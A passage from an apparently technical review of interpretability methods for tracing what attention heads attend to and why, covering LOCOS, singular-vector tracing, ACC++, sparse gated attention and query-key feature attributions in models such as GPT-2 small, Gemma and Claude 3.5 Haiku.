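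Gema and colleagues tested the rankings on NoLiMa, a benchmark that hides facts the model must interpret to answer a question. They disabled heads by replacing each head's query with an average query, then scored the model's answers against the correct ones using ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B with the top 50 heads disabled.

| Ranking | ROUGE-L |
| --- | --- |
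| No heads disabled | 0.401 |
| Retrieval score, measured on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Retrieval score, measured on literal copying | 0.292 |
| Attention to the planted fact, minus the rest | 0.148 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |

The fourth row is a control that uses the LOCOS formula with α in place of φ. On this model, more than half of the improvement over the retrieval score on NoLiMa comes from dropping the requirement that tokens match and from comparing the fact with the rest of the text. Neither step uses what the head writes. Across the six models tested, LOCOS did clearly better than the control on three and about as well on two. On Gemma-3-27B the control did better, with ROUGE-L falling to 0.118 after 20 heads, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS. Comparing attention weights carefully can evidently find many of the right heads, but less reliably than LOCOS.

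LOCOS picks heads that raise the answer's logit, so disabling them might hurt the answer simply because of how they were chosen. To test this, Gema and colleagues disabled the heads with the most negative scores, which also affect the answer's logit strongly but draw on text outside the planted fact. Performance stayed near the baseline. Disabling the top LOCOS heads left simple arithmetic and recall of well-known facts nearly intact, but on Qwen3-8B it cut accuracy on MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that combine several facts, from 0.55 to 0.08. On additional benchmarks, LOCOS caused the largest drop in only six of 12 model-benchmark combinations.

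LOCOS does not show where the answer was worked out. If the text names Yuki before the Eiffel Tower, an earlier head may already have copied "Yuki" to the position of "Tower", and the LOCOS head may only copy it again. The formula also ignores what later layers do with a head's output, so heads whose effect is indirect get low scores. When Gema and colleagues compared their ten highest-scoring heads with the top ten by activation patching, only two heads appeared in both lists for Qwen3-8B and three for Gemma-3-12B. They recommend interpreting the top heads as collectively important.

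### Corrections that need only one forward pass

The correction to a sparse map that takes the least compute is to multiply each kept weight by the length of f(x) at its source, as Kobayashi and colleagues do. Most links to a sink would then shrink to almost nothing. This correction can't restore links the search has already dropped.

To change which links survive, one could include the length in the search itself. The softmax divides all of a query's weights by the same total, so ranking keys by α‖f(x)‖ gives the same order as ranking them by

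s + ln ‖f(x)‖

where s is the scaled query-key score. In the earlier example, this puts the key with weight 0.1 and length 5 ahead of the key with weight 0.9 and length 0.1. The extra term needs one number per key in each head, so its cost grows only in proportion to the length of the text. However, a mask chosen this way would tend to drop sinks and so make idle heads write too much. It would be safer to run the model with the sinks included and to use the corrected ranking only for drawing the map. Value lengths may also vary sharply between neighbouring tokens, which would make the hierarchical search less accurate.

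LOCOS also needs only one forward pass per example, and it uses a direction that matters for the answer instead of length. The researcher has to know the correct answer and where the relevant fact is, but a reasoning trace has no planted fact. LOCOS is also likely to miss useful heads that gather evidence from many places, because subtracting the rest of the text lowers their scores.

None of these corrections explains why a head attended where it did. In the Mary Smith example, the length of the previous-token head's contribution at "Smith" shows that the head wrote something there, but not that the induction head read it. The previous-token head's LOCOS score at the final position would probably be close to zero, because the head affects the answer only by changing where the induction head attends.

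## How can one tell what one head passes to another?

Suppose a head in layer 5 brings information to a block through one kept link, and a head in layer 9 reads the same block through another. The later head could have used what the earlier head wrote, but the masks don't show that it did.

To find out what one head passed to another on a given text, a researcher first has to identify the channel, the direction or small subspace that the later head reads from. The researcher then measures the signal, which is what the earlier head wrote into that channel.

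### Finding channels in the weights

The oldest measure needs no text at all. Elhage and colleagues proposed a composition score for two heads in different layers:

CS(W₁, W₂) = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. W₁ is the product of the earlier head's value and output matrices, which determines what it can write. For query and key composition, W₂ is the product of the later head's query and key matrices; for value composition, it is the product of the later head's value and output matrices. The score is low if the earlier head writes mostly in directions that the later head does not read.

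The score worked in toy models, but *Talking Heads* found that in GPT-2 small, pairs of heads that interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. A rough calculation suggests this is because sharing one direction barely raises the score. If each head uses 64 equally strong directions in a stream of 768 dimensions, the score is about 0.036 when both sets of directions are random, and about 0.039 when the heads share one direction exactly and the others are random.

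*Talking Heads* therefore uses the singular value decomposition (SVD) to split each head's matrix into a sum of simple components. Each component reads along one direction, multiplies the result by a number called the singular value, and writes along another direction. The reading directions are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the writing directions. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 components. In the invented example, the component that writes in the shared direction scores 0.125 with the later head, compared with 0.036 for a random one.

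The real heads showed a similar contrast. One component of inhibition head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average for query composition with mover head 9.9. Duplicate-token head 3.0 used two of its components for value composition with the inhibition heads. But *Talking Heads* found no such small channel for key composition between previous-token heads and induction heads, the connection that matters in the Mary Smith example.

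Editing the weights confirmed that the channels affect attention. Deleting the highest-scoring component of a single inhibition head generally reduced the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7–14%, although deleting head 7.3's had little effect. Scaling the output of head 8.10 along one direction switched the mover head's attention between the first and second name, whatever the names were, so this channel carries a name's position in the sentence rather than its identity.

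The inhibition channels also matter in a task where a list is repeated with one item missing and the model must output that item. Setting three of the channels according to the position of the correct item raised accuracy on three-item lists from 64% to 86%. This isn't a usable way to improve the model, because the intervention requires knowing the correct answer.

A channel in the weights is available on every input, so this method can't show whether two heads used it on a particular text. *Talking Heads* also could not compute query and key composition scores for models with rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on their position. Pythia and Gemma both use this encoding.

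### An attention score as a sum over directions

Later methods combine the weights with the model's activations on one text. Before the softmax, a head's score for query position d and key position s is

score = x_dᵀ Ω x_s, where Ω = W_Q W_Kᵀ

Here x_d and x_s are the residual-stream vectors at the two positions, and W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices. The SVD of Ω is

Ω = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

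where σ_i is a singular value, u_i is a direction on the query side and v_i is its partner on the key side. Substituting this into the score gives

score = Σ_i (x_d · u_i) σ_i (v_i · x_s)

A term is large and positive only if the query's vector extends along u_i, the key's vector extends along v_i, and the signs agree.

In this invented example, a head has two pairs of directions, with singular values 2 and 1. The query position is the final "to" in the Mary-and-John sentence, and its vector has components 2 along u₁ and 1 along u₂. For simplicity, the row has only three keys and the scores are already scaled.

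| Key | Along v₁ | Along v₂ | Term 1 | Term 2 | Score | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mary | 1 | 1 | 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | 5 | 0.936 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.047 |
| store | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.017 |

The first pair of directions provides most of the score for "Mary". The second pair adds 1 to that score but 2 to the score for "John", so it draws attention away from "Mary". A method based only on the score for "Mary" would count both pairs as increasing attention to it.

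### Singular-vector tracing

In GPT-2 small, many of a head's 64 terms are small or negative. In 2024, Franco and Crovella defined the noise as the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. If the terms are 9, 4, 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −2, the last four are noise, because they add up to −1 and including the 4 would make the sum positive. The remaining terms, 9 and 4, are the signal, and their sum of 13 is close to the full score of 12. In the "Mary" example, both terms are positive, so the rule keeps both.

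The number of signal terms each head used fit its function. Previous-token head 4.11 mainly used one direction and inhibition head 8.6 about six. Duplicate-token head 3.0 used a broad set, as expected of a head that checks whether two tokens are identical.

To find out which earlier heads wrote the signal, Franco and Crovella compute each head's contribution:

contribution = Σ_(i in S) √σ_i (u_i · o)

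where S is the set of signal directions and o is what the earlier head wrote at the query position. For the key position, v_i replaces u_i. The square root divides the singular value equally between the two sides.

The trace started at three mover heads and kept the smallest set of earlier heads that together supplied at least 70% of the total contribution. It then repeated this step at each of those earlier heads, but only where the head put more than half its attention on one key. It excluded attention to the first token, which was treated as idle.

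With all 64 directions included for head 9.9, many earlier heads had high contributions and the known connections didn't stand out. After filtering to only the signal directions, inhibition head 8.6 was the most prominent, and 7.3 and 7.9 were also visible.

Across 256 prompts of 14–20 tokens, 52% of the heads on the most frequent edges belonged to the circuit found in earlier patching work, and the trace recovered 69% of that circuit. Some of the disagreement may be due to omissions in the earlier circuit, such as head 2.8, which attends to the verb and feeds heads 4.11 and 8.6.

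Removing the signal on a single edge nearly always made the model worse at the task, and strengthening it generally made the model better. The edits were tiny, with a cosine similarity above 0.999 between the vectors before and after, so broad damage to the residual stream is unlikely to explain these effects. However, the 50% and 70% cutoffs were arbitrary, and the trace left out MLPs.

### Attention-causal communication

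Franco and Crovella (2025) framed tracing as an explicit causal question in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. Their poster on the work, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, describes the goal as finding the smallest set of upstream components and the smallest subspace such that a head would not have attended to a given pair of tokens if those components had not written to that subspace. They call this attention-causal communication (ACC).

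ACC accounts for competition between keys by subtracting the average score of all the other keys from the chosen key's score. The result, called relative attention, is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 for "Mary". The first pair of directions contributes 4 and the second contributes 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so ACC selects only the first. Because relative attention is a sum, ACC can then divide it among the components that wrote to the selected directions.

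An average is an imperfect substitute for the softmax. Relative attention is always positive when a key gets more than an even share of the attention, but it can also be positive when the key gets much less. If three keys score 2, 5 and −5, the first has a relative attention of 2 but an attention weight below 5%, because a key's softmax weight depends mostly on the highest competing score.

ACC also found what Franco and Crovella call control signals, which make heads attend to an attention sink. In GPT-2 these signals were at the attended token, and in Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, they were at the token doing the attending. Some of the directions involved are nearly identical across heads, so sinks may depend partly on a signal that many heads read.

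### ACC++ in four steps

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, replaced relative attention with the actual attention weight. Their method, ACC++, has four steps:

1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens, with the query at position d and the key at position s.
2. Split the residual stream at d into the outputs of the upstream components, which are the token embedding and all earlier heads and MLPs.
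3. Project each output onto each query-side singular direction. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
4. Rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight, and remove them from the top until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals.

ACC++ then does the same on the key side with the v directions. To remove a candidate there, it removes that component's output along the direction at every key position, because the query's attention weights depend on all the keys.

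The ranking uses integrated gradients, which adds up a candidate's influence while all the scores grow from zero to their real values:

IG_c = ∫₀¹ p_s(t) [C_cs − Σ_j C_cj p_j(t)] dt

C_cj is what candidate c adds to the score of key j, and p_j(t) is the attention weight on key j when all scores are multiplied by t. The expression in brackets is what the candidate adds to the chosen key's score minus the weighted average of what it adds to all keys' scores. A candidate that raises every key's score equally therefore gets zero.

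In the "Mary" example, suppose three components wrote the vector at "to":

| Upstream component | Along u₁ | Along u₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head A | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Head B | 0.8 | 0 |
| Token embedding | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Head A's output along u₁ ranks highest. Removing it lowers the score for "Mary" from 5 to 3 and the weight from 0.94 to 0.67. Head B's output along u₁ ranks next, and removing it as well lowers the score to 1.4 and the weight to 0.29. If the threshold is 0.5, the search stops there and reports two signals. The embedding's output along u₂ has a negative rank value, because removing it alone would raise the weight on "Mary" to 0.96.

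Franco and colleagues set the threshold to c/n, where n is the number of tokens the query can attend to and c is between 1.5 and 2.5. They chose this range because it roughly separated near-uniform attention from unusually concentrated attention in all three models they studied. A lower c gives a larger graph.

ACC++ needs only one forward pass of the model. Head 9.9 in GPT-2 small has 118 upstream components and 64 directions, which makes about 7,550 candidates on each side. Testing each by rerunning the model would take thousands of passes. ACC++ saves the component outputs from its one pass and builds a table of how much each candidate adds to each key's score. To remove a candidate, it subtracts that candidate's row from the scores and recomputes one softmax.

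To build a circuit for a whole prompt, ACC++ starts with components that directly affect the answer's logit and finds the signals behind each pair of tokens they attend to. It then repeats the search from the heads that wrote those signals until there is nothing left to trace. ACC++ also works with rotary position encoding because it applies the rotation to the token vectors first, which lets it use one SVD per head for all positions.

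The table shows the average size of the circuits for the Mary-and-John task.

| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |

In Gemma-2 2B, ACC++ removed 97% of the edges. On a task about gendered pronouns, it reduced the model's graph from 806 edges to seven. Most signals used one singular direction. ACC++ agreed with published circuits about as well as ACC did.

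A smaller graph is easier to read but not necessarily more complete. ACC++ stops removing candidates as soon as the weight is low enough, so it can omit weaker contributors. In the "Mary" example, the embedding also wrote 0.2 along u₁, in the same channel as heads A and B, but the final circuit doesn't include it.

### What the signals contain

To describe the signals in 100 prompts, Franco and colleagues searched ordinary text for the pairs of tokens where each signal was strongest and had a language model propose a short description of the signal. A language model judge then checked whether the description fitted those pairs better than random ones. The researchers counted a signal as interpretable if the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of signals tested.

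| Model | Signals tested | Interpretable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 13,406 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 15,316 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 22,223 | 31% |

The largest model had the lowest share, which is discouraging for work on larger ones, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

The circuits also varied with the wording of the prompt. Franco and colleagues compared them using the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the fraction of edges in either circuit that appear in both. They counted an edge as shared only if it used the same direction in both circuits. GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the correct name came first or second in the opening clause. Pythia-160M's fell into many smaller groups based on surface wording, such as whether the sentence began with "While" or "Then".

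In GPT-2 small, mover head 9.9 appears in both groups but receives very different signals. When the correct name comes second, four heads mark it with a signal that the language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". Inhibition head 8.6 writes the matching feature at "to", and head 9.9 attends to the marked name. When the correct name comes first, the signals correspond to more general patterns, such as a token that repeats or mirrors an earlier one.

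The signals that head 9.9 received at "to" in the two groups had a negative cosine similarity, so they pointed in partly opposite directions. This fits the finding in *Talking Heads* that moving along one direction switches between suppressing the first name and suppressing the second. Averaging over both kinds of prompt could therefore partly cancel a signal that matters in each.

A similar difference appeared between languages. mGPT used many of the same components for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the task, but some signals were specific to one language. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. Average distances between circuits correlated with the languages' syntactic distance (0.83) and their historical relatedness (0.88). These correlations are weak evidence because four languages give only six pairs, although the correlations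 were similar in Gemma-2 2B.

Sparse masks could easily miss these differences. If the same heads attend from the word "to" to the correct name in two prompts, the masks might look alike even though different information led them to attend to that name.

### Do singular vectors match features?

This tracing assumes that a head's singular vectors line up with features, the directions that a model uses to represent concepts. There is no obvious reason why they should. Singular vectors are perpendicular by definition, but a model may represent more features than it has dimensions, and then they can't all be perpendicular.

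*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) tested the assumption in a toy model whose features could be observed directly. The model had to represent 20 features in 10 dimensions, and its one attention head had to attend whenever one specific feature was in the query and another was in the key. After training, the head's query-key matrix had one large singular value, and the two corresponding singular vectors pointed along those two features. The two features also became perpendicular to all the others.

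Singular vectors also aligned with features in a larger toy model with 20 pairs of features. Franco and colleagues prove that the alignment is exact in an idealised setting with one pair, if the features are spread evenly in all directions. Features in real models are spread less evenly. When the researchers made the toy model's features about as uneven as those they estimated in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between singular vectors and features stayed above 0.75. This is far better than chance, but at 0.75 a singular vector captures only about 56% of a feature's squared length.

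The researchers couldn't observe the features of a real model, so they tested the prediction that, if singular vectors align with features, a few of these vectors should account for most of a head's relative attention. In Pythia-160M, the number required fell during training to between one and four for the heads they studied. This sparsity disappeared when they rotated the singular vectors at random but left the singular values unchanged. The largest contributions often came from directions with the smallest singular values, so a few dominant singular values can't explain the result. Still, the evidence is indirect, because sparse scores could arise without each direction representing one concept.

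*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang et al., 2026) used a language model to describe the top three singular vectors of every head in Llama 3.2 1B. In one layer 11 head, a query-side vector responded to words about festivals, and the paired key-side vector responded to months, holidays and seasonal events. In this head, "pumpkin" attended to "Halloween", and zeroing the pair's singular value disrupted that attention. Other singular vectors in the same head concerned locations, so a single label such as "Halloween head" would be misleading.

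Cho and colleagues caution that high scores for such descriptions do not prove that a direction is meaningful, because earlier studies obtained plausible descriptions even for random features. Many of the singular vectors they tested scored zero, and a vector may have more than one meaning. The same caution applies to the percentages for ACC++, which come from a similar procedure. A random direction might also pass a test that compares a signal's strongest examples with random text.

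They may also miss important vectors by choosing only the top three, because the largest contributions in Pythia-160M often came from small singular values. ACC++ avoids this problem because it ranks all directions by their effect on a particular text.

### Causes of attention and causes of the answer

ACC++ shows that removing certain signals would stop a head from attending to a token, but not that the model's answer would change. The head might move a value close to zero, or another head might do the same job. Starting the trace at components that directly affect the answer reduces this problem for the last head in the chain, but each earlier step tests only whether a signal affected attention.

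Franco and colleagues tested whether the traced signals affected performance on the Mary-and-John task by removing or strengthening some of them. These changes often had a measurable effect, while changes to random signals had much weaker effects. This is good evidence that the traced signals matter on that task. Other traces would need the same kind of test, or activation patching, to show that their signals caused the answer.

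An ACC++ edge also covers only query and key composition, so ACC++ would include the value-composition link from head 3.0 to head 7.9 only if head 3.0 also affected where head 7.9 attends. Ferrando and Voita's information flow routes trace what heads move but don't explain why heads attend where they do, so running both methods on the same prompt would cover more of the path than either alone.

Neither ACC nor ACC++ explains what made an MLP write a signal, so a trace can stop at an MLP without reaching the text that the signal came from. Attribution graphs built from learned features can continue through MLPs, but they require a separate replacement model. All results for ACC++ also come from modestly sized models and short prompts.

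### Choosing token pairs in a long text

A researcher could use sparse masks to choose which pairs of tokens ACC++ examines in a long text. For each head that directly affects the answer, the researcher would look up the blocks kept for the final query block and compute token-level attention within them. ACC++ would then find the signals behind the strongest pairs, and the researcher would use the masks of the heads that wrote those signals to find the next pairs. In the Mary Smith text, the mask would lead the researcher to the link from the second "Mary" to "Smith". On the key side, ACC++ could then identify the previous-token head's output at "Smith", which the masks alone do not connect to the induction head.

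The mask would also make the calculation much smaller. ACC++'s table has one column for each key, so with 7,550 candidates and 100,000 keys it would have about 755 million entries. With k = 6 and 32-token blocks, the mask would leave only 192 keys, and the table would shrink to about 1.4 million entries.

But leaving out keys changes the competition that ACC++ measures. If a signal works by lowering the score of a strong competing key, and the mask has already dropped that key, the signal will seem unimportant. This is a particular risk when the retained mass is low. It would also be better to take the queries, keys and component outputs from the dense run, since the pruned run may contain different signals.

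The threshold would also need care, because it depends on the number of keys. With c = 2.5, it is 0.000025 for 100,000 keys and 0.013 for 192. To push a weight of 0.5 below the threshold, ACC++ would have to lower the chosen key's score relative to the others by about 10.6 with all the keys, but only by about 4.3 with the kept ones. The same link could therefore have many more signals when the trace uses all the keys. Franco and colleagues say it is unclear what effect their threshold rule has outside the settings they studied.

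Tracing back from a single answer may not require a mask. ACC++ needs one row of an attention map at a time, and computing an exact row for 100,000 tokens takes 100,000 dot products. Computing one row for each of the 272 heads in Gemma 3 4B takes about 27 million, roughly half a percent of the number needed for one head's full causal map. A researcher could use the masks to survey the text and choose where to start, then compute exact rows at the positions the trace visits.

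## What changes when the model itself attends sparsely?

Stream prunes a model that learned to attend to everything. Each sparse mask therefore describes an artificial run, and a researcher has to argue that the findings also hold for an ordinary run. The alternative is to change the model so that it has few links, and then read those links directly. Interpretability researchers make models sparse to get simpler circuits, while companies do it to process long texts at lower cost. Several large models released in 2025 and 2026 select a limited set of tokens for each query in normal operation.

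### A gate on every link

Draye, Lei and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, take a trained model and give every link in every head a gate, which is either open or closed. The gate between query i and key j is a random draw:

A_ij ~ Bernoulli(σ(q_i · k_j)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns the dot product of the query and the key into the probability that the gate is open. The head computes its attention weights as usual, multiplies each one by its gate, and mixes the values:

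output = [A ⊙ softmax(QKᵀ / √d)] V

Here ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and d is the number of entries in a key. The gates use the head's existing queries and keys, so training can start from the original weights. A standard approximation, the Gumbel-softmax trick, lets gradients pass through the random draws.

The gate probabilities in a layer add up to its expected number of open links, E|A_l|. Training tries to make this number as small as possible while keeping the language-modelling loss, CE, at or below a target τ:

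minimise Σ_l E|A_l| subject to CE ≤ τ

To enforce the constraint, Draye and colleagues introduce a multiplier λ and solve

max over λ > 0, min over θ: Σ_l E|A_l| + λ(CE − τ)

where θ stands for the model's weights. Training alternates between changing θ to lower this expression and changing λ to raise it. In its simplest form, the second step is λ ← λ + η(CE − τ), with a small step size η. Suppose the target is 3.50. At a loss of 3.46, λ falls, the penalty on links counts for relatively more, and the model closes gates. If that pushes the loss up to 3.53, λ rises and the model goes back to improving its predictions. When the loss of one model spiked about 100,000 steps into training, the pressure for sparsity eased by itself until the model had recovered.

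The researcher has to choose the target τ, but not the strength of the penalty. A tight target slows training, while a loose one lowers the model's performance. Draye and colleagues also add a term that keeps the new model's predictions close to the original's.

### The same row under a mask and under a gate

The table compares a top-k mask with k = 1 to two gate settings, using the row for "sat" from the "The cat sat" example.

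| Key | Full attention | Top-k, k = 1 | Only the gate at "cat" open | All gates closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0 |
| sat | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0 |

A top-k mask that keeps only "cat" gives it a weight of 1, because the mask acts before the softmax. A gate acts after the softmax, so "cat" keeps its weight of 0.67 and the other 0.33 is dropped. If all the gates are closed, the query receives nothing, which can't happen with a top-k mask.

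This gives idle heads an alternative to the attention sink. In the original GPT-2 small, attention to the first token stays high through the later layers. In Draye and colleagues' version, it drops sharply after the first three layers and is close to zero from layer 5 (zero-indexed) onward.

The gates also depend on the overall level of the scores, which the softmax ignores. Before scaling, the scores in this row are 2, 4 and 0, so the gates are open with probabilities of 0.88, 0.98 and 0.50, and the expected number of links is 2.36. Lowering all three scores by 6 leaves the softmax weights unchanged but reduces the expected number of links to 0.14. A retrained head can therefore use the overall level of its scores to control whether it reads anything.

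However, the softmax still includes keys whose gates are closed. If the score for "The" rose, the weight on "cat" would fall, even though the map shows no link to "The". A missing link in such a model means that no content came from that position, but the position may still have affected how much came from elsewhere.

### What the model can do with so few links

Draye and colleagues retrained GPT-2 small on all its weights and OLMo-7B, a larger open model, through a small set of added ones.

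| | GPT-2 small | OLMo-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Active links | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Length of training texts, in tokens | 64 | 512 |
| Training time on one H100 GPU | 7 days | 14 days |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets. The targets allow a small loss of quality, about 2% more perplexity for GPT-2 and 4% for OLMo. OLMo also largely kept its scores on standard benchmarks.

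The percentages are hard to compare across text lengths. In a text of 64 tokens, a head has 2,080 possible causal links, and 0.22% of them is four or five links. If the percentage refers to the full attention matrix, including the half that the causal mask excludes, it is nine links. Either way, most queries in most heads of the sparse GPT-2 have no links. In OLMo, at 512 tokens, queries average between one and just over two links each.

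The method's longest test used Llama 3.2 1B on texts of 8,192 tokens. Draye and colleagues trained a dense and a sparse version on the same 5 billion tokens. The dense version found a planted fact 91.8% of the time and a passkey 92.5% of the time, and the sparse version found them 91.9% and 92.2% of the time. But even with only about 0.4% of links active, a query at this length still attends to 16 to 33 keys on average, many more than in GPT-2. Draye and colleagues call the result preliminary and leave lengths of 64,000 tokens and above as an open problem.

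The clearest maps come from a toy model that adds two-digit numbers. It has four layers with one head each. In the first layer, each digit of the answer attends to the digits to be added. In the second, it attends to the carry, but only when there is one. A model trained without the penalty got the same sums right with attention scattered over all positions. But the toy model was trained with a fixed penalty throughout, so it doesn't show that retraining can bring an existing model to such a tidy solution.

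### Smaller circuits

To measure circuit size, Draye and colleagues ranked a model's heads by how much patching each one changed the model's preference for the correct answer. They then kept the top-ranked heads, froze everything else, and counted how many heads were needed to preserve 90% of that preference. To copy a letter from a repeated sequence, the original GPT-2 needed 61 of its 144 heads and the sparse one needed nine. Most of the nine look like textbook induction heads, with each token attending to one earlier token at a fixed distance.

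They repeated this on the Mary-and-John task and the "greater than" task with years. They also tested OLMo on longer Mary-and-John prompts and a task about documenting Python functions. Across these tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

The reduction in heads is more informative than the reduction in edges. The sparse GPT-2 has only about one 450th as many links, so its circuits would probably have fewer edges even if the computation were organised in the same way. The training objective doesn't limit the number of heads, because the penalty counts links regardless of which heads they belong to. At the lower end, however, a circuit 1.4 times smaller is not much easier to read.

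### Which heads carry an edge between features?

A circuit of heads shows which components matter but not what they represent. Attribution graphs address this by using features as nodes, where each feature is a direction that represents a concept. To get features for a whole model, researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, which replaces the MLPs and approximates their outputs using a large dictionary of features. Draye and colleagues' transcoders have 24,576 features per layer.

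An edge in the graph measures how much one feature contributes to another on a particular prompt:

a = fᵀ J g

Here f is the direction the earlier feature writes in, g is the direction the later one reads from, and J describes how a small change at the first location affects the second. To calculate J, the researcher holds the attention weights and all other nonlinear steps constant, which makes every contribution additive.

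This produces one number per edge, summed over every path through the attention heads. GPT-2 small has 11 attention layers after its first MLP. In each, the information either stays in the residual stream or passes through one of 12 heads, so there are 13¹¹ combinations, about 1.8 trillion, before counting the positions it could pass through. Barez and colleagues also note that transcoders only approximate the MLPs, and that the graphs can have so many nodes and edges that a researcher must prune or cluster them to make sense of them.

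Draye and colleagues measure a head's share of an edge by blocking all paths through that head and seeing how much of the edge disappears. They can do the same for a single key-query pair. In a sparse model, pairs with closed gates contribute zero and can be skipped, which cuts the time per graph from several hours to several minutes. Over ten graphs, the original GPT-2 needed 16.1 times as many key-query pairs and 3.4 times as many heads as the sparse model to account for 90% of an edge.

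The paper's main example is the prompt `The opposite of "large" is "`, which the model should complete with "small". In the sparse model, five heads account for 80% of the connection from features about size to the output "small", compared with more than 40 heads in the original model. The sparse model's five heads all attend directly from the final position to "large", in parallel.

They then looked for the features that made the five heads attend to "large". On the key side, the strongest features were about size and opposites, which suggests that an earlier step had already moved information about "opposite" to the position of "large". On the query side, the strongest were mostly features that respond to words in quotation marks. This is a plausible account of how the model finds the word whose opposite it needs, although it rests on attribution scores for a single prompt.

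### Query-key attributions

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same gap without changing the model. The Anthropic team studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model much larger than GPT-2.

They avoid the explosion of paths by finding features in the residual stream at every layer, using sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a vector from a few active features. Each edge then spans only one layer, so it can pass through at most one attention step. A head's share of an edge, which they call its head loading, is

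a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) × attention weight

where a_s and a_t are the strengths of the source and target features, v_s and v_t are their directions, and V_h and O_h are the head's value and output matrices. As in LOCOS, a head with a large weight gets a low score if what it writes is irrelevant to the target.

A query-key attribution then explains why the head attended there. Kamath and colleagues write the query-side vector as a sum of features, plus a constant and whatever the autoencoder failed to capture, and do the same on the key side. Multiplying out the dot product gives one term for every pair:

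score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (f_iᵀ W_QK g_j) + terms with the constants and errors

Here a_i and f_i are the strength and direction of a query-side feature, b_j and g_j are those of a key-side feature, and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. ACC++ splits the same score along the head's singular directions, so it needs no autoencoder. Autoencoder features are easier to describe than singular directions, but the accuracy of the feature split is limited by how well the autoencoder reconstructs its input.

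The method can show the step missing from the induction head's map in the "Mary Smith" example. Kamath and colleagues gave Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", which it completes with "Sue". In the heads that attend to "Sue", a query-side "Mary" feature matched a key-side feature for the token after "Mary". Query-side and key-side features for the names of aunts and uncles also matched. Both matches contributed to the attention to "Sue", but a mask would have shown only a single link.

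In a simpler version with "Aunt Sally", removing the aunt-and-uncle features from the keys of the important heads made Haiku stop repeating "Sally" and predict common aunt names instead. This required changing about 3–10% of the model's heads. Holding the attention of all other heads fixed reduced the number needed by more than half, apparently because later heads otherwise compensate for the ones that stop attending.

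Kamath and colleagues also studied opposites, using the French prompt Le contraire de "petit" est ". Suppressing "opposite" features on the query side made Haiku predict synonyms of "petit" instead of "grand". Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but weaker effect. In the sparse GPT-2, the "opposite" features appeared on the key side, so Draye and colleagues' example agrees only partly with these results, although they regard it as agreeing.

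Query-key attributions explain individual scores but not how scores compete with each other, so they can't directly show why a head didn't attend to other positions. Kamath and colleagues have the scores for those positions, but for now they have to inspect them by hand.

Other researchers have since made similar tools for open models. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes graphs for Qwen3-1.7B in which attention has its own sparse features, each listed with the query-key pairs that made it attend. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* instead looks for small subspaces that queries and keys share, and finds some that encode categories of meaning.

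### The objections to top-k

Draye and colleagues considered top-k attention as a way to make an already trained model interpretable, but rejected it. Their first objection was that a hard limit breaks the model's performance. Stream partly addresses this with its dense early layers and its two-token check. But matching two tokens on one text is much easier than preserving the average loss over a large body of text, as the gated models do.

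They also argue that the method is sensitive to the choice of k, since a small k removes necessary links and a large one leaves a map too dense to read. Searching for the smallest k that works on each text removes the guesswork, but that k is still a compromise across all the pruned heads.

The strongest objection to Stream is that top-k gives every query the same number of links, and Stream has no way around this. In a text of 64 tokens, even k = 1 keeps 64 of the 2,080 causal links in a head, or 3%. This is about 14 times the share that the sparse GPT-2 uses, and most of the extra links would belong to heads with no relevant tokens to attend to.

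### Are they still the original model's circuits?

Pruning has a clear advantage over retraining because it leaves the weights unchanged. A retrained model may predict text about as well as the original and still work differently inside. Draye and colleagues compared the original and retrained versions of GPT-2 on the Mary-and-John and "greater than" tasks, and found that 40–50% of the most important heads in one model were also among the most important in the other. This overlap is well above chance. Two random lists of 20 of the 144 heads, for example, would share about 14% of their heads.

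Individual links matched much less well. Each sparse head's open links were compared with the same number of the original head's strongest links. Across 300 texts, 5–10% of the links were the same, compared with 2–5% when heads were paired at random.

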